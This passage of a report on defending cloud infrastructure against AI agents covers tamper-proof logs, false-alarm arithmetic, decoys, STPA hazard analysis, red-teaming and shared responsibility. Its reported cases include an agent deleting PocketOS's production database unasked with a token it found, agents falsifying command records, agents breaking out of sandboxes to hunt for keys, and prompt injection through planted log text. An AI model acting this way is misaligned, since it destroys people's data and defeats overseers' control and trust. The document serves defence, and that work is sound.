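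All of this depends on logs that the agent, or anyone who takes it over, can't alter. AWS writes the CloudTrail log itself, which allowed Brucato and Clark to reconstruct almost two hours of activity. But an administrator may be able to turn off logging or delete stored logs, so a company should copy them to a separate account where neither the agent nor its usual administrators can delete anything. An agent's own description of its work is a poor substitute, since some of OpenAI's agents falsified their command records.

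The logs also have to cover the right activity. Before using the victim's AI models, the intruder in the Sysdig case checked that the company hadn't turned on logging of prompts and answers. CloudTrail shows which models the intruder called, but not what the intruder used them for.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose a company's agents take one million actions a month, ten of them harmful. Its detector catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Then

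true alarms = 10 × 0.9 = 9

false alarms = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

share of alarms that are true = 9 / 1,009 ≈ 0.9%

Harmful actions are so rare that the detector would raise about 111 false alarms for every true one, even though it sounds accurate. This is known as the base-rate problem. At ten minutes per alarm, staff would spend about 168 hours a month reviewing alarms, roughly one person's full-time job. They would probably start to dismiss them without much thought, as many people do with approval prompts.

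Catching more of the harmful actions would barely help, because a detector that caught all ten would still raise about 1,000 false alarms. For half of its alarms to be true, a detector that catches nine of the ten could wrongly flag only about one harmless action in 111,000.

The example treats each action separately. If the ten harmful actions belong to one attack, catching any one early may be enough, so engineers could make the detector less sensitive to reduce false alarms. But if they are ten unrelated mistakes by an agent, each one the detector misses could do separate damage.

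The following figures, invented for illustration, show how other measures would change the result:

| Measure | Assumption | Harmful actions caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | As above | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Detector, then AI triage | The AI dismisses 95% of false alarms and 10% of true ones | 8.1 | 50 | 14% |
| Two detectors that must agree | Their errors are independent | 8.1 | 1 | 89% |
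| Decoys | Five harmful actions and one harmless action touch a decoy | 5 | 1 | 83% |
| Pause on irreversible actions | 200 actions are irreversible, including four harmful ones | 4 | 196 | 2% |

The result for two detectors is probably better than they would achieve in practice, because their errors are rarely independent. For example, both would flag a major software release as unusual.

In AI triage, a model investigates alarms before a person sees them. AWS has released a preview of an agent that does this for GuardDuty, its threat-detection service. Holmes, in *Introducing the Amazon GuardDuty investigation agent*, says it cuts investigations from hours to minutes. The preview allows ten investigations per account per day (InfoQ, 2026), or about 300 a month, which is less than a third of the alarms in the example. InfoQ also notes that the agent works only with GuardDuty's findings and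 related AWS data, which makes its conclusions easier to check.

AWS also uses AI to analyze its own logs, and its *Building AI defenses at scale* says this has cut engineers' average analysis time from six hours to seven minutes. These figures measure speed, but a company also needs to know how often the AI dismisses a real attack. Attackers can try to cause such errors by planting text in the logs, as Pandey and Bhujang did. It would be safer to have the model rank alarms for people to review than to let it close serious ones without human review.

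If the company pauses irreversible actions for review, staff have to examine 200 actions instead of 1,009 alarms, and they can do so before any of the 200 takes effect. Only four of the paused actions (2%) are harmful, but the pause catches all four without any software having to recognise them as harmful. The company can rely on ordinary monitoring for the other six harmful actions if it has a way to reverse them.

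### Decoys that no task should touch

A decoy is a resource that nobody needs for legitimate work, such as a fake database or password, so any use of it is suspicious, whatever the reason. *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* suggests leaving a decoy AWS key in an old-looking credentials file. Anyone who tries the stolen key triggers an alert. The guide also describes decoy documents and database copies that send an alert when someone opens or imports them.

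Companies can also plant decoys for attackers interested in AI agents. *Build a Decoy MCP Server to Catch AI Agent Attackers* describes a fake tool server whose tools appear to read secrets and search a production database. The developer lists the server in the agent's settings but tells the agent not to connect to it. An attacker who reads the settings may try the server, and the guide describes any such contact as a high-confidence signal of an attack.

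In the Sysdig case, the intruder tried to take on a role called `Administrator` six minutes into the attack. A decoy role with that name and no useful permissions could have raised an alert two minutes before the intruder got administrator keys. Most people couldn't respond that quickly, but software could have suspended the stolen key in time.

Where a decoy is placed matters because one on the open internet attracts a lot of idle scanning. OffSeq's *AI-Native security platform* summarises an experiment with a public decoy tool server between May and July 2026. About 1,000 sources reached the server, but only 24 exploited it. Somebody later used three of the stolen decoy credentials against a live AWS account, which is much stronger evidence of bad intent than a visit to the server.

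Even private decoys can cause false alarms. The guide to honeytokens warns that decoy web links are the noisiest kind, because people click on them and automated programs fetch them. A company's own agent may also open a decoy file while making an inventory. Blocking the agent from every decoy would prevent this, but the company would lose a way to catch the agent misbehaving. Eric Brandwine, a senior AWS engineer, told Computertrends that agents stuck on an impossible task start trying absurd things, such as breaking out of their sandboxes and looking for other keys. A decoy key that the agent can find but never needs would catch some of this behavior.

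AWS uses information from its decoy network to automatically block some known scanning attacks. Companies should be more careful with automatic shutdowns, because an attacker with a stolen production credential could trigger a decoy on purpose to make the company disable its own service. Pausing only that credential's irreversible actions would do less harm if the alarm was false or triggered deliberately.

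Decoys work best against someone who is exploring. If the retailer's agent wrongly decides that `orders-archive` is unused and deletes it using a permission it already has, it may never touch a decoy.

### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software is used by car-rental businesses for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The deletion took nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Crane, wrote the next day.

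The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in staging, it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume (a cloud disk) at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

The agent needed a token to delete the volume, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane says the company did not know it could also delete production volumes. The agent sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, which held the live database, and Railway's API carried it out without requiring confirmation.

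When Crane asked why it had done this, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. This explanation, which Crane presents as a confession, is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model writes such explanations afterward, based on the conversation it is given. The deletion request is much better evidence of what the agent did.

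PocketOS's regular backups were on the same volume, and according to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume also deletes its backups. PocketOS got its service running again from the newest backup it could recover, but that was three months old and had none of the bookings made since. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

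Railway then recovered the missing data. Crane announced this in a message on 27 April, which Tom's Hardware reproduces in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). The article says the restoration was apparently complete. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's account and says the customer has all its data back.

#### Where reports disagree

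Crane calls 23 April the day before the incident, which puts the deletion on 24 April, the date the AI Incident Database also gives. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) dates it to "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday.

Neither PocketOS's nor Railway's account gives the exact length of the outage, but the missing bookings took about three days to return. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) calls it a 30-hour outage. Crane wrote that more than 30 hours had passed since the deletion and Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data, but PocketOS was already running on the old backup by then.

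Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane says every Railway token had unlimited power. Railway says it offered tokens limited to one workspace, or to one project and environment, but admits that this choice wasn't obvious when creating a token. Railway is the better source on which tokens existed, but Crane still has a point, because Railway doesn't describe any of them as limited to particular operations, such as managing domains. A token limited to staging would have prevented this deletion, but one limited to production might still have allowed it.

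Railway says it keeps separate off-site backups in case of disaster, and that the deletion made backups look unavailable to the customer. It doesn't say which copy it used for the recovery. PocketOS couldn't use that copy on the Saturday, so it didn't help the people waiting for their cars.

### Limiting damage whatever its cause

Several measures could have limited the damage at PocketOS even if nobody had predicted that an agent would misread a staging problem. They would work much the same way against a spiteful employee or a thief.

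Delayed deletion is the simplest safeguard. Railway's dashboard already waited 48 hours before deleting a volume, so that people could change their minds, but its API deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the delay to the API and to the deletion of backups. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion, so with this delay PocketOS could have cancelled it and lost nothing.

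A delay before permanent deletion helps only if someone notices the deletion in time. If an agent deletes a database at 4 p.m. on a Friday, a 48-hour delay ends on Sunday afternoon, when a small company may have nobody at work. The company should receive an alert immediately, and the delay should be longer than the company's longest break. The agent's credential also must not allow it to shorten the delay or permanently erase data that is waiting for deletion.

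Delaying the deletion of a storage volume doesn't stop an attacker from destroying data inside the database. Shivam's *First AI-run ransomware attack highlights emerging cyber threat landscape* describes an attack, which Sysdig named JADEPUFFER, in which an AI agent got into a company's database server, encrypted more than 1,300 records, deleted the originals and then wiped entire databases. A company needs backups to recover from such an attack.

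Backups need separate credentials as well as a separate location, because an off-site copy is still in danger if the agent's token can delete it. A company can have a backup system copy the data on a schedule under an identity the agent can't use, and give only a third identity permission to delete old copies. The company should also practise restoring its data from the backups. PocketOS found out how old its usable backup was only after it needed to restore from it.

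The more often a company makes backups, the less data it loses. With one backup a night, it loses at most about a day of changes, compared with three months at PocketOS. Keeping backups longer helps when the damage is hard to notice. If an agent introduces an error into customer records and nobody notices for 40 days, a company that keeps backups for 30 days will have only damaged copies.

Keeping staging and production in separate accounts, each with its own credentials, limits how far a mistake in one can spread. PocketOS had a staging environment, but the token worked across everything in the company's Railway account. Separate accounts wouldn't have helped if the agent could still have found a production token in its files, so production credentials also have to stay off machines where staging agents work. In the Sysdig case, the intruder controlled one account in an organisation and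 tried to enter the account that managed the others, but failed because the role it requested didn't exist there.

Rate limits give people time to react to attacks that need many requests. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* describes an incident investigated by the internet company Cloudflare. Attackers used a stolen token with no rate limit to make about 400 requests for copies of databases in an hour. Cloudflare didn't confirm whether the requests succeeded, but a limit of two an hour would have blocked almost all of them and made the rest easy to notice.

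Rate limits on deletion should apply to the whole account. If each identity could delete five resources an hour, an intruder with the 19 identities in the Sysdig case could delete 95. The most important resources also need delayed deletion, because a rate limit would not have protected PocketOS, which lost its database to a single request.

Revoking credentials quickly is the main way to stop an attack in progress. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* found that compromised identities played a part in 83% of the compromises it examined from the second half of 2025. But revoking the first stolen credential may not be enough. The intruder in the Sysdig case had created a new administrator and new keys for existing users. One of the intruder's scripts would also have opened a way into the rented machine that needed no AWS credentials. Responders therefore need a list of everything the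 stolen identity created or changed, including other identities and running machines.

While they work that out, they can cut off access more broadly. Sygnia recommends accepting cloud management requests only from trusted locations and restricting outgoing connections to approved destinations. These restrictions may interrupt legitimate work, so a company should decide in advance who can order them and make sure its responders won't lock themselves out. The restrictions don't stop an agent already working from a trusted location, so the company would have to suspend that agent directly.

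### What recovery can't reverse

Backups can't make stolen data secret again. In the Sysdig case, the intruder collected stored secrets, program code, logs and internal files. The company could make the stolen passwords and keys useless by replacing them, but it had no way to recall the code, logs or internal files.

Good backups are a strong defence against attackers who encrypt a victim's data, but they don't stop criminals from demanding money to keep stolen data private. *Out of the Crypt* (2026) reports that attackers encrypted data in 78% of the extortion cases Unit 42 handled in 2025, down from around 90% or more in earlier years.

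Some operational damage is permanent as well. When Sygnia's attacker emptied the message queues, any orders or payments waiting there would have been lost unless another system had a copy. Railway restored PocketOS's bookings, but the rental businesses had already had to work through Saturday without them. An agent can't take back an email once someone has read it.

Most of the protection for personal data has to come before a theft, because a customer can't change a home address or medical history as easily as a password, which takes minutes to replace. A company can keep less personal data, remove it from logs and give agents access only to the records they need.

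## How can designers look for dangers nobody has listed?

Some harm can't be undone, so a company needs to find dangers before its agent goes into service. Designers can learn quickly from other people's incidents by taking a catalogue of known attacks and checking whether each would work against their system. They can also start with a list of losses that must not happen and work backwards to whatever could cause them. This takes longer, but it can lead to dangers that nobody has reported.

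### What the catalogues offer

In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, published a list of ten risks for AI agents: hijacked goals, misuse of tools, abuse of identity and privileges, supply-chain weaknesses, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, misplaced human trust and rogue agents. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) explain in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that the list responds to past incidents, and name an example for six of the ten risks. They put the destructive prompt in Amazon Q under misuse of tools and the database deletion at Replit under rogue agents.

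MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains a larger catalogue called ATLAS. It sorts attacks on AI systems by tactics (an attacker's aims at each stage) and techniques (ways of achieving those aims). According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the September 2025 version had 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 narrower sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies. It also began labelling techniques by the strength of the evidence behind them. The label "feasible" covers attacks that have worked in research, so the catalogue can include an attack before criminals use it.

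The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, published the MAESTRO framework in February 2025. MAESTRO divides an agent system into seven layers, including the model, its data, the infrastructure it runs on and the other agents it interacts with. Besides using the framework's list of threats, designers look for threats within each layer and ones that cross from one layer to another.

MITRE updated ATLAS only three times in 2024. It now updates it every month and has begun to publish rapid reports on major incidents, according to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026). A project with 16 companies added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies.

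Monthly updates shorten only part of the delay. Somebody still has to discover an attack, report it and describe it well enough for others to use, and companies then have to adjust their controls. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how MITRE studied incidents involving the OpenClaw agent and identified the techniques that attackers relied on most. The findings are useful to defenders, but they came after the incidents. MITRE also adds attacks to ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems, after they happen. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October version added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

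A catalogue entry may also come close to a new danger and still miss it. OWASP's entry on communication between agents covers forged messages that mislead other agents. Checking OpenAI's test environment against that entry would probably have revealed no channel to protect, because the agents weren't supposed to communicate.

### Working back from a loss

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of MIT developed in the early 2000s, is a method for working back from losses. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) describes accidents in which every part worked as designed. In one, a car-rental company in Washington state had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When customers took the cars on a ferry, its movement set off the devices, and the ferry system came to a standstill until tow trucks could remove the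 cars. According to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), AI systems can also cause a loss while every component is working properly.

The retailer from the earlier examples could apply STPA's four steps to an agent that is allowed to change the routes in its cloud network.

First, the people with a stake in the system list the losses they can't accept. The retailer might choose these:

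- L1: Customers can't place orders.
- L2: Outsiders obtain customers' data.
- L3: Staff lose the ability to control or repair the systems.

The analysts then list the hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss under the worst outside conditions. A hazard shouldn't name a cause such as "a hacked agent", because that would draw attention away from other causes. The retailer's hazards might be:

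- H1: The shop can't reach its database (leads to L1).
- H2: Customers' data travels over a path the company hasn't approved (leads to L2).
- H3: Engineers can't see or change the state of the network (leads to L1 and L3).

Reversing each hazard gives a constraint. H3, for example, becomes "engineers must always be able to see and change the state of the network".

Second, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands and what information comes back. Here an engineer instructs the agent, the agent sends route changes to the control plane, and the control plane changes the network. Monitoring data comes back to the agent and the engineer. The diagram should also include the release pipeline if it can change the same routes, since its changes might conflict with the agent's. Each controller, whether a person or a program, bases its commands on a process model,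 its picture of the system's current state.

Third, the analysts consider four ways each command could be unsafe. Giving the command could cause a hazard, and so could failing to give it. A normally safe command could come at the wrong time or in the wrong order. An action that takes time, such as gradually moving traffic to a new path, could stop too soon or last too long.

| Route change | Example | Hazard | Constraint |
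|---|---|---|---|
| Made | To end a slowdown, the agent sends payment traffic around the firewall | H2 | Customers' data must always pass through the firewall |
| Not made | The agent doesn't restore a route after maintenance | H1 | An engineer must receive an alert if the route isn't back on time |
| Wrong order | The agent removes the old route before the new one works | H1 | The new route must carry test traffic first |
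| Stops too soon | The agent moves outgoing traffic to a new path but not the replies, which then reach a firewall that never saw the requests and drops them | H1 | Something other than the agent must be able to finish or undo the change |
| Lasts too long | A temporary path around the firewall stays in place after the repair | H2 | Every temporary path must expire |

The order of steps matters a great deal in real networks. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, argue that the main challenge with a new configuration is introducing it without temporary disruption, rather than finding it.

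Fourth, the analysts write scenarios that explain why an unsafe command might occur or a safe one might not take effect. Suppose an engineer approves a route change, and neither the engineer nor the agent knows that the shop's error reports travel over the same route. The change cuts the shop off from its database and stops the error reports. Reported errors fall to zero, so the agent concludes that the repair worked and closes the incident.

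A team working from an attack catalogue would probably miss this danger, because it involves no attacker and the agent had permission and approval. OWASP's broad category of cascading failures covers false signals, but the team would still have to work out that this agent can silence its own alarms. STPA leads analysts to the danger more directly because they have to examine the information each controller depends on. The retailer could send monitoring data over a path the agent can't change and have the agent treat missing reports as a fault.

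Stopping the agent can also be dangerous. If a security team sees a burst of route changes and revokes the agent's credentials, the network may be left with only some of the changes finished. A separate program could restore the last working routes, but it would be another controller that can change the network, so the analysts would need to examine it too.

Leveson and Thomas ask analysts to consider whether an attacker could cause each scenario, for instance by forging or blocking the information a controller receives. An attacker who blocked the retailer's error reports could make the agent accept a bad route. The retailer's two precautions would also help here.

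In 2021, a program at Google caused an outage because it acted on incorrect data. The program reduced the computing quota of any service that consistently used less than its share. It received a wrong figure for one critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service was using. Google had built in a delay of several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but nobody was notified of the pending cut, and the program made it as designed. Google's engineers had paid a lot of attention to how the program adjusted quotas and less to the accuracy of the figures it received.

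### What hazard analysis has found

Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes the others found and many more, at much lower cost, but they are not neutral judges of the method. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) tested STPA with 21 students against two older methods. These were failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which examines how each component could fail, and fault tree analysis (FTA), which traces an accident back through combinations of failures. Three groups of seven each studied the software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system, using a different method for each system.

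| Method | Share of all reported safety requirements | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| FTA | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA produced the most requirements but took the longest, which contradicts the handbook's claim about effort, at least for beginners. It produced only about 10% more requirements per minute than FMEA. The shares of reported requirements add up to 100%, so they compare how much each method produced but don't measure how much it missed. The results for each method also come from only three group reports.

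Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also cite an earlier comparison on an aircraft's wheel brakes, with Leveson as lead author. In that comparison, STPA found hazards that the standard aviation process had omitted, particularly ones involving software and human factors.

Hazard analyses of AI agents have identified plausible dangers, but nobody has yet confirmed how common they are. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used STPA to study an imaginary AI company whose coding agent can change the company's software. They found that staff might recognise a danger and still shut the agent down too late because the company's decision procedure is slow.

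Carlucci and colleagues also used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to look for ordinary variations in people's and programs' work that could combine to cause harm. They suggest that reviewers who read an agent's explanation alongside its code may check only whether the two match, and that code written by the agent could gradually become the standard by which people and tests judge its later work. They worked from public documents, so they present these as possibilities for companies to check. FRAM also assumes that nobody is deliberately trying to evade the controls.

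In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) turned the results of an STPA-style analysis into rules that software can enforce. In their example, a calendar agent moves a work meeting that clashes with its user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, then mentions the appointment in an email to coworkers. Doshi and colleagues worked back from two losses, a leak of private information and a delay in telling people about changes. One resulting rule forbids emails containing details that must be kept private from the recipient, and the other requires the agent to email every attendee immediately after it changes an event.

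Ordinary permissions can't express the second rule, because they can block an action but can't require one. The retailer would need a similar rule to make its agent test the connection after every route change.

Doshi and colleagues checked the rules in a small mathematical model by having a program search every sequence of steps up to a set length. The program quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them, and the agent could still reschedule meetings with the rules in place. The researchers had not yet built the software to enforce the rules on a real agent.

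The largest reported use of STPA on software is at Google, which says it found hundreds of scenarios in some of its most complex systems before they caused outages. Google doesn't say how many would have happened, or how many its usual methods would have found.

### Cost, judgement and gaps

Each of Google's analyses took weeks of engineering time. Google calls STPA a "paper and pencil method", but the company needed more experts and had to develop its own training. Thomas (2024) says in *STPA Scenarios New Approach* that people need practice with a qualified instructor to become proficient. A company as small as PocketOS probably couldn't afford to analyse everything its agent does, but it could analyse the few commands that might put it out of business, such as deleting a storage volume.

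AI can do some of this work, but it adds new risks. Carlucci and colleagues used language models to suggest scenarios, and warn that this can skew which ones people consider. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools that perform safety analysis. The dangers it identifies include someone steering the analysis with a doctored system description, and a report being released before its errors are resolved.

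The results also depend on who does the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts would plausibly draw a different control structure and find different hazards. Writing down each step at least lets others challenge it.

Leveson and Thomas say their four types of unsafe command are "provably complete", but even if they are, analysts still have to think of the right losses, circumstances and connections. For example, someone who diagrammed OpenAI's test environment before the agents' message board appeared might have drawn a line from every agent to the package store but none between agents. No method can prove that such a diagram includes everything important, so companies also need ways to find out where their analysis is wrong.

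### Keeping a register of assumptions

Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to document their assumptions. A company can keep these in a register that lists, for each assumption, the control that relies on it and the events that should trigger a new check.

Installing a stronger model should be one of those events. Carlucci and colleagues point out that an agent's behaviour can change overnight with a new model, while its monitoring remains calibrated to the old one. They also describe slower changes, in which exceptions to permissions accumulate, staff remove alerts that haven't caught anything, and agents produce more code without any increase in reviewers' time. The retailer's register might include these entries:

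| Assumption | Control that depends on it | Recheck when | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gives up on impossible tasks | No time limit on its sessions | The model changes | Give it an impossible task in a sealed test environment |
| An intruder makes only a few attempts an hour | The threshold for security alerts | The model changes, or agents start making many more requests | Have the new model probe a test network and count the alerts |
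| Engineers read each plan before approving it | Approval of route changes | The model changes, or the number of plans doubles | Include a harmful plan that can't run |
| The agent can't cut off its own monitoring | Automatic reversal of failed changes | The model, its permissions or the network changes | Block each route in a test copy and see whether alerts still arrive |

If an assumption fails its test, the company can keep the old model or reduce the agent's permissions until engineers replace the control. Customers of hosted agents may not control when the model changes, so they need the provider to tell them in advance.

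A register can't include an assumption that nobody realises they are making. Outsiders who try to break the system may expose some of those.

### Red-teaming with a forbidden outcome

In red-teaming, a company has people attack its system to find weaknesses. Some exercises rehearse known methods. For example, the project that expanded ATLAS produced playbook structures and initial scenarios for prompt injection against company chatbots. Such exercises can show whether a defence works against a known attack, but testers who follow a script are unlikely to discover a new one.

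A company can look for unlisted dangers by naming a forbidden outcome and letting testers choose how to cause it. The retailer might ask them to get a customer's record to an outside address, or to make the shop unreachable for ten minutes. The testers could plant text in logs, give the agent vague instructions, set it two conflicting tasks or interrupt it halfway through a change.

The testers need a copy of the live system with invented data and the agent's real permissions, since an agent with fewer permissions would have fewer ways to do harm. The company should judge success by the outcome, such as whether the record arrived, not by the agent's own account. If the testers use AI agents, the copy must be isolated well enough that those agents can't attack anyone else.

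A failed attack is weak evidence of safety. If 20 independent attempts fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%. Even that figure assumes future attackers will be no more resourceful than the testers. That assumption seems risky, because participants in a competition run by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues beat every defence they faced.

### Reporting near misses

A near miss is an event that could easily have caused a loss but didn't. In the attack on Amazon Q, for example, only a syntax error kept the destructive prompt from running. Near misses reveal dangers in real use before anyone suffers a loss. If somebody had noticed the pending quota cut in the weeks before it took effect, Google could have avoided its 2021 outage, and an investigation might have uncovered both the false figures and the missing notice.

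Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others in US aviation have been able to report safety problems confidentially to NASA. NASA removes identifying details before sharing the reports, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't use them to punish the people who sent them. Engineers who work with AI agents need similar protection, because a useful report may involve admitting that they approved a dangerous command without reading it.

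A report on an infrastructure agent should record what somebody asked it to do, what it tried, what stopped it, and whether the company had intended that to stop such an action. If a deletion fails because the agent's role forbids it, a planned control has worked, but if the network just happened to be down, the next attempt may succeed.

Software can automatically report some near misses, such as refused deletions and contact with decoys. Staff then need to pick out the surprising ones, compare them across teams, and use them to correct the control structure and the register of assumptions. Such comparisons might have brought together the early warnings at OpenAI, which reached different teams.

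The number of reports is a poor measure of safety. It may rise because staff have become better at noticing problems, or fall because they have stopped reporting them.

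## Who is responsible for preventing the harm?

Teams within one company can compare their near misses, but an infrastructure agent can depend on four companies, each of which knows something the others don't. They are the model's developer, the maker of the agent product, the cloud provider and the deployer, which is the organisation that puts the agent to work. In the PocketOS deletion, these were four separate companies:

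| Party | At PocketOS | What it alone can do | What it usually doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Anthropic | Retrain the model and compare misuse across many customers | Which of a customer's databases are in use |
| Product maker | Cursor | Choose the model's built-in tools and when the product stops to ask | What the credentials on a customer's machine permit |
| Cloud provider | Railway | Delay or refuse a request, whoever sent it | Why the request came |
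| Deployer | PocketOS | Decide what the agent works on and which credentials it can reach | Flaws in the other companies' software |

One company can also fill several of these roles. Amazon blamed the Kiro outage on a user's misconfigured access role, but Amazon was the user's employer, Kiro's maker and the cloud provider.

### What AWS leaves to its customers

The security guide for AWS's hosted agent divides responsibility between AWS and the customer. In the June 2026 version, which dates from before the agent could change resources, AWS is responsible for protecting the agent's infrastructure, its built-in tools and the data it retrieves. The customer has seven responsibilities, including giving the agent's roles suitably narrow permissions, checking any MCP servers they add, and ensuring that connected sources contain "trusted data that is unlikely to be used to attempt prompt injection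 attacks".

Only the customer can judge how narrow the roles should be, because AWS doesn't know which databases a company could lose without serious harm. The customer also has to check again whether the roles are narrow enough each time it adopts new features that extend the agent's reach. For November 2026 alone, AWS lists 25 changes to the agent's documentation, some of them for features such as connectors to tool servers run by outside partners and a way to connect all of an organisation's accounts.

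No company with a public website can fully meet the duty to connect only trusted data. AWS asks customers to limit who can use the systems that feed the agent, which helps against an employee who might edit a tag or a ticket. But any visitor to the retailer's website can add text to its logs through a failed login. The retailer could disconnect every log that contains visitors' text, but the agent would then struggle to diagnose many faults.

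As written, the duty lets AWS blame the customer for almost any successful prompt injection. A more realistic duty would require customers to control who can edit tags, tickets and runbooks, and to assume that some hostile text will still get through.

AWS says the agent's models have AI Safety Level 3 protections, including classifiers that detect prompt injection. Anthropic introduced that label mainly for safeguards against weapons misuse, so the label alone is little evidence that the agent would recognise a false diagnosis in a log.

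AWS could also give every customer a tool like AIOpsShield, which removes text written by visitors from logs, but customers would have to help set it up because they know their own applications best.

### The case for each party

Deployers decide whether to use an agent, and they benefit from its work. They know which systems are live, and they can withhold permissions that the task doesn't need. If they didn't have to pay for the damage, they would have less reason to withhold them.

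*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that deployers are often smaller and less technically capable than the companies that supply them. Putting the whole burden on one party makes it liable for things it can't know or control. PocketOS, for instance, says it didn't know that its token could delete a volume. *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that PocketOS's founder blamed the surrounding systems, including Railway's API, more than the model's decision.

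Product makers and cloud providers set the defaults, which many customers never change, and they can fix a flaw for everyone. AWS edited its ready-made policy for the agent's changes on 19 August 2026, eight weeks after creating it. Edits to such a policy automatically apply to every role that uses it. This is a good reason to make AWS responsible for known flaws, although a bad edit would spread just as widely.

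However, a provider can't choose one default that suits every customer. For example, AWS's limits stopped Takayama's agent from restoring a firewall rule that the application needed. A provider also can't tell whether a customer meant to delete a database unless it asks.

Model developers can notice patterns that no single customer would see. A company whose key has been stolen sees its own unexpected bill, while the developer may see the same person using twenty stolen keys. Developers can also train a model to stop and ask before it deletes anything, which would help in every product that uses the model. But they know much less about a customer's systems than the customer does, and they can't monitor an open-weight model that somebody runs privately.

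### How the Singapore Consensus divides the work

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which grew out of an international meeting on AI safety in May, has a companion report on managing the risks of agents. In it, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) divide the work of least privilege between three parties:

- Agent developers should tie permissions to the current task instead of the agent's lasting identity, and decide which actions are always out of bounds. They should also build in rate limits and a check before each use of a tool.
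- Deployers should adapt those limits to their own operations and require fresh authorisation for anything outside them. They should also keep the agent from having too much access to the machine it runs on.
- Cloud platforms should provide isolated environments with restricted access to files and networks, which deployers need to enforce their limits.

The duty to enforce the isolation is shared by whoever controls the product, which for a hosted agent is normally the provider. If the retailer ran somebody else's coding agent on rented machines, it would share the duty with its cloud provider.

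Under the principle of traceable identity, model developers should tell deployers about important changes to a model so that deployers can verify the agent again. Developers have no separate duty under least privilege.

This division assigns most tasks to a party that can do them, but one party's failure can prevent another from doing its share. For example, a deployer can't give its agent a token limited to managing web domains if the cloud provider doesn't offer one. Bengio and colleagues call their findings exploratory and say that least privilege is "not yet an enforceable regulation". They also say that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that companies need stronger incentives to use them.

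### What is only guidance

The US standards agency NIST began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 on agents' identity, security and ability to work together, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). On 27 October, NIST published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

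Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026) summarises NIST's principles. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should leave a record that it can't alter. NIST admits that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle, so a company might not be able to follow all ten today. NIST has not yet published its practical guide.

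A second document, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), sets out ten voluntary practices for dealing with agents that go beyond their instructions. (US federal agencies must now use the term "super intelligence" for AI.) The document advises companies to expect that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations, and to notify affected parties and the government after an incident. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but may also apply to deployers.

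The three agencies define a control incident as a significant action that nobody instructed and that breaks the operator's explicit or implicit limits. Because this definition depends on what the operator intended, it could cover dangers that no catalogue lists. But the agencies treat an action caused by prompt injection as instructed, so it would not count as a control incident if an agent obeyed a planted log entry.

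### What is binding

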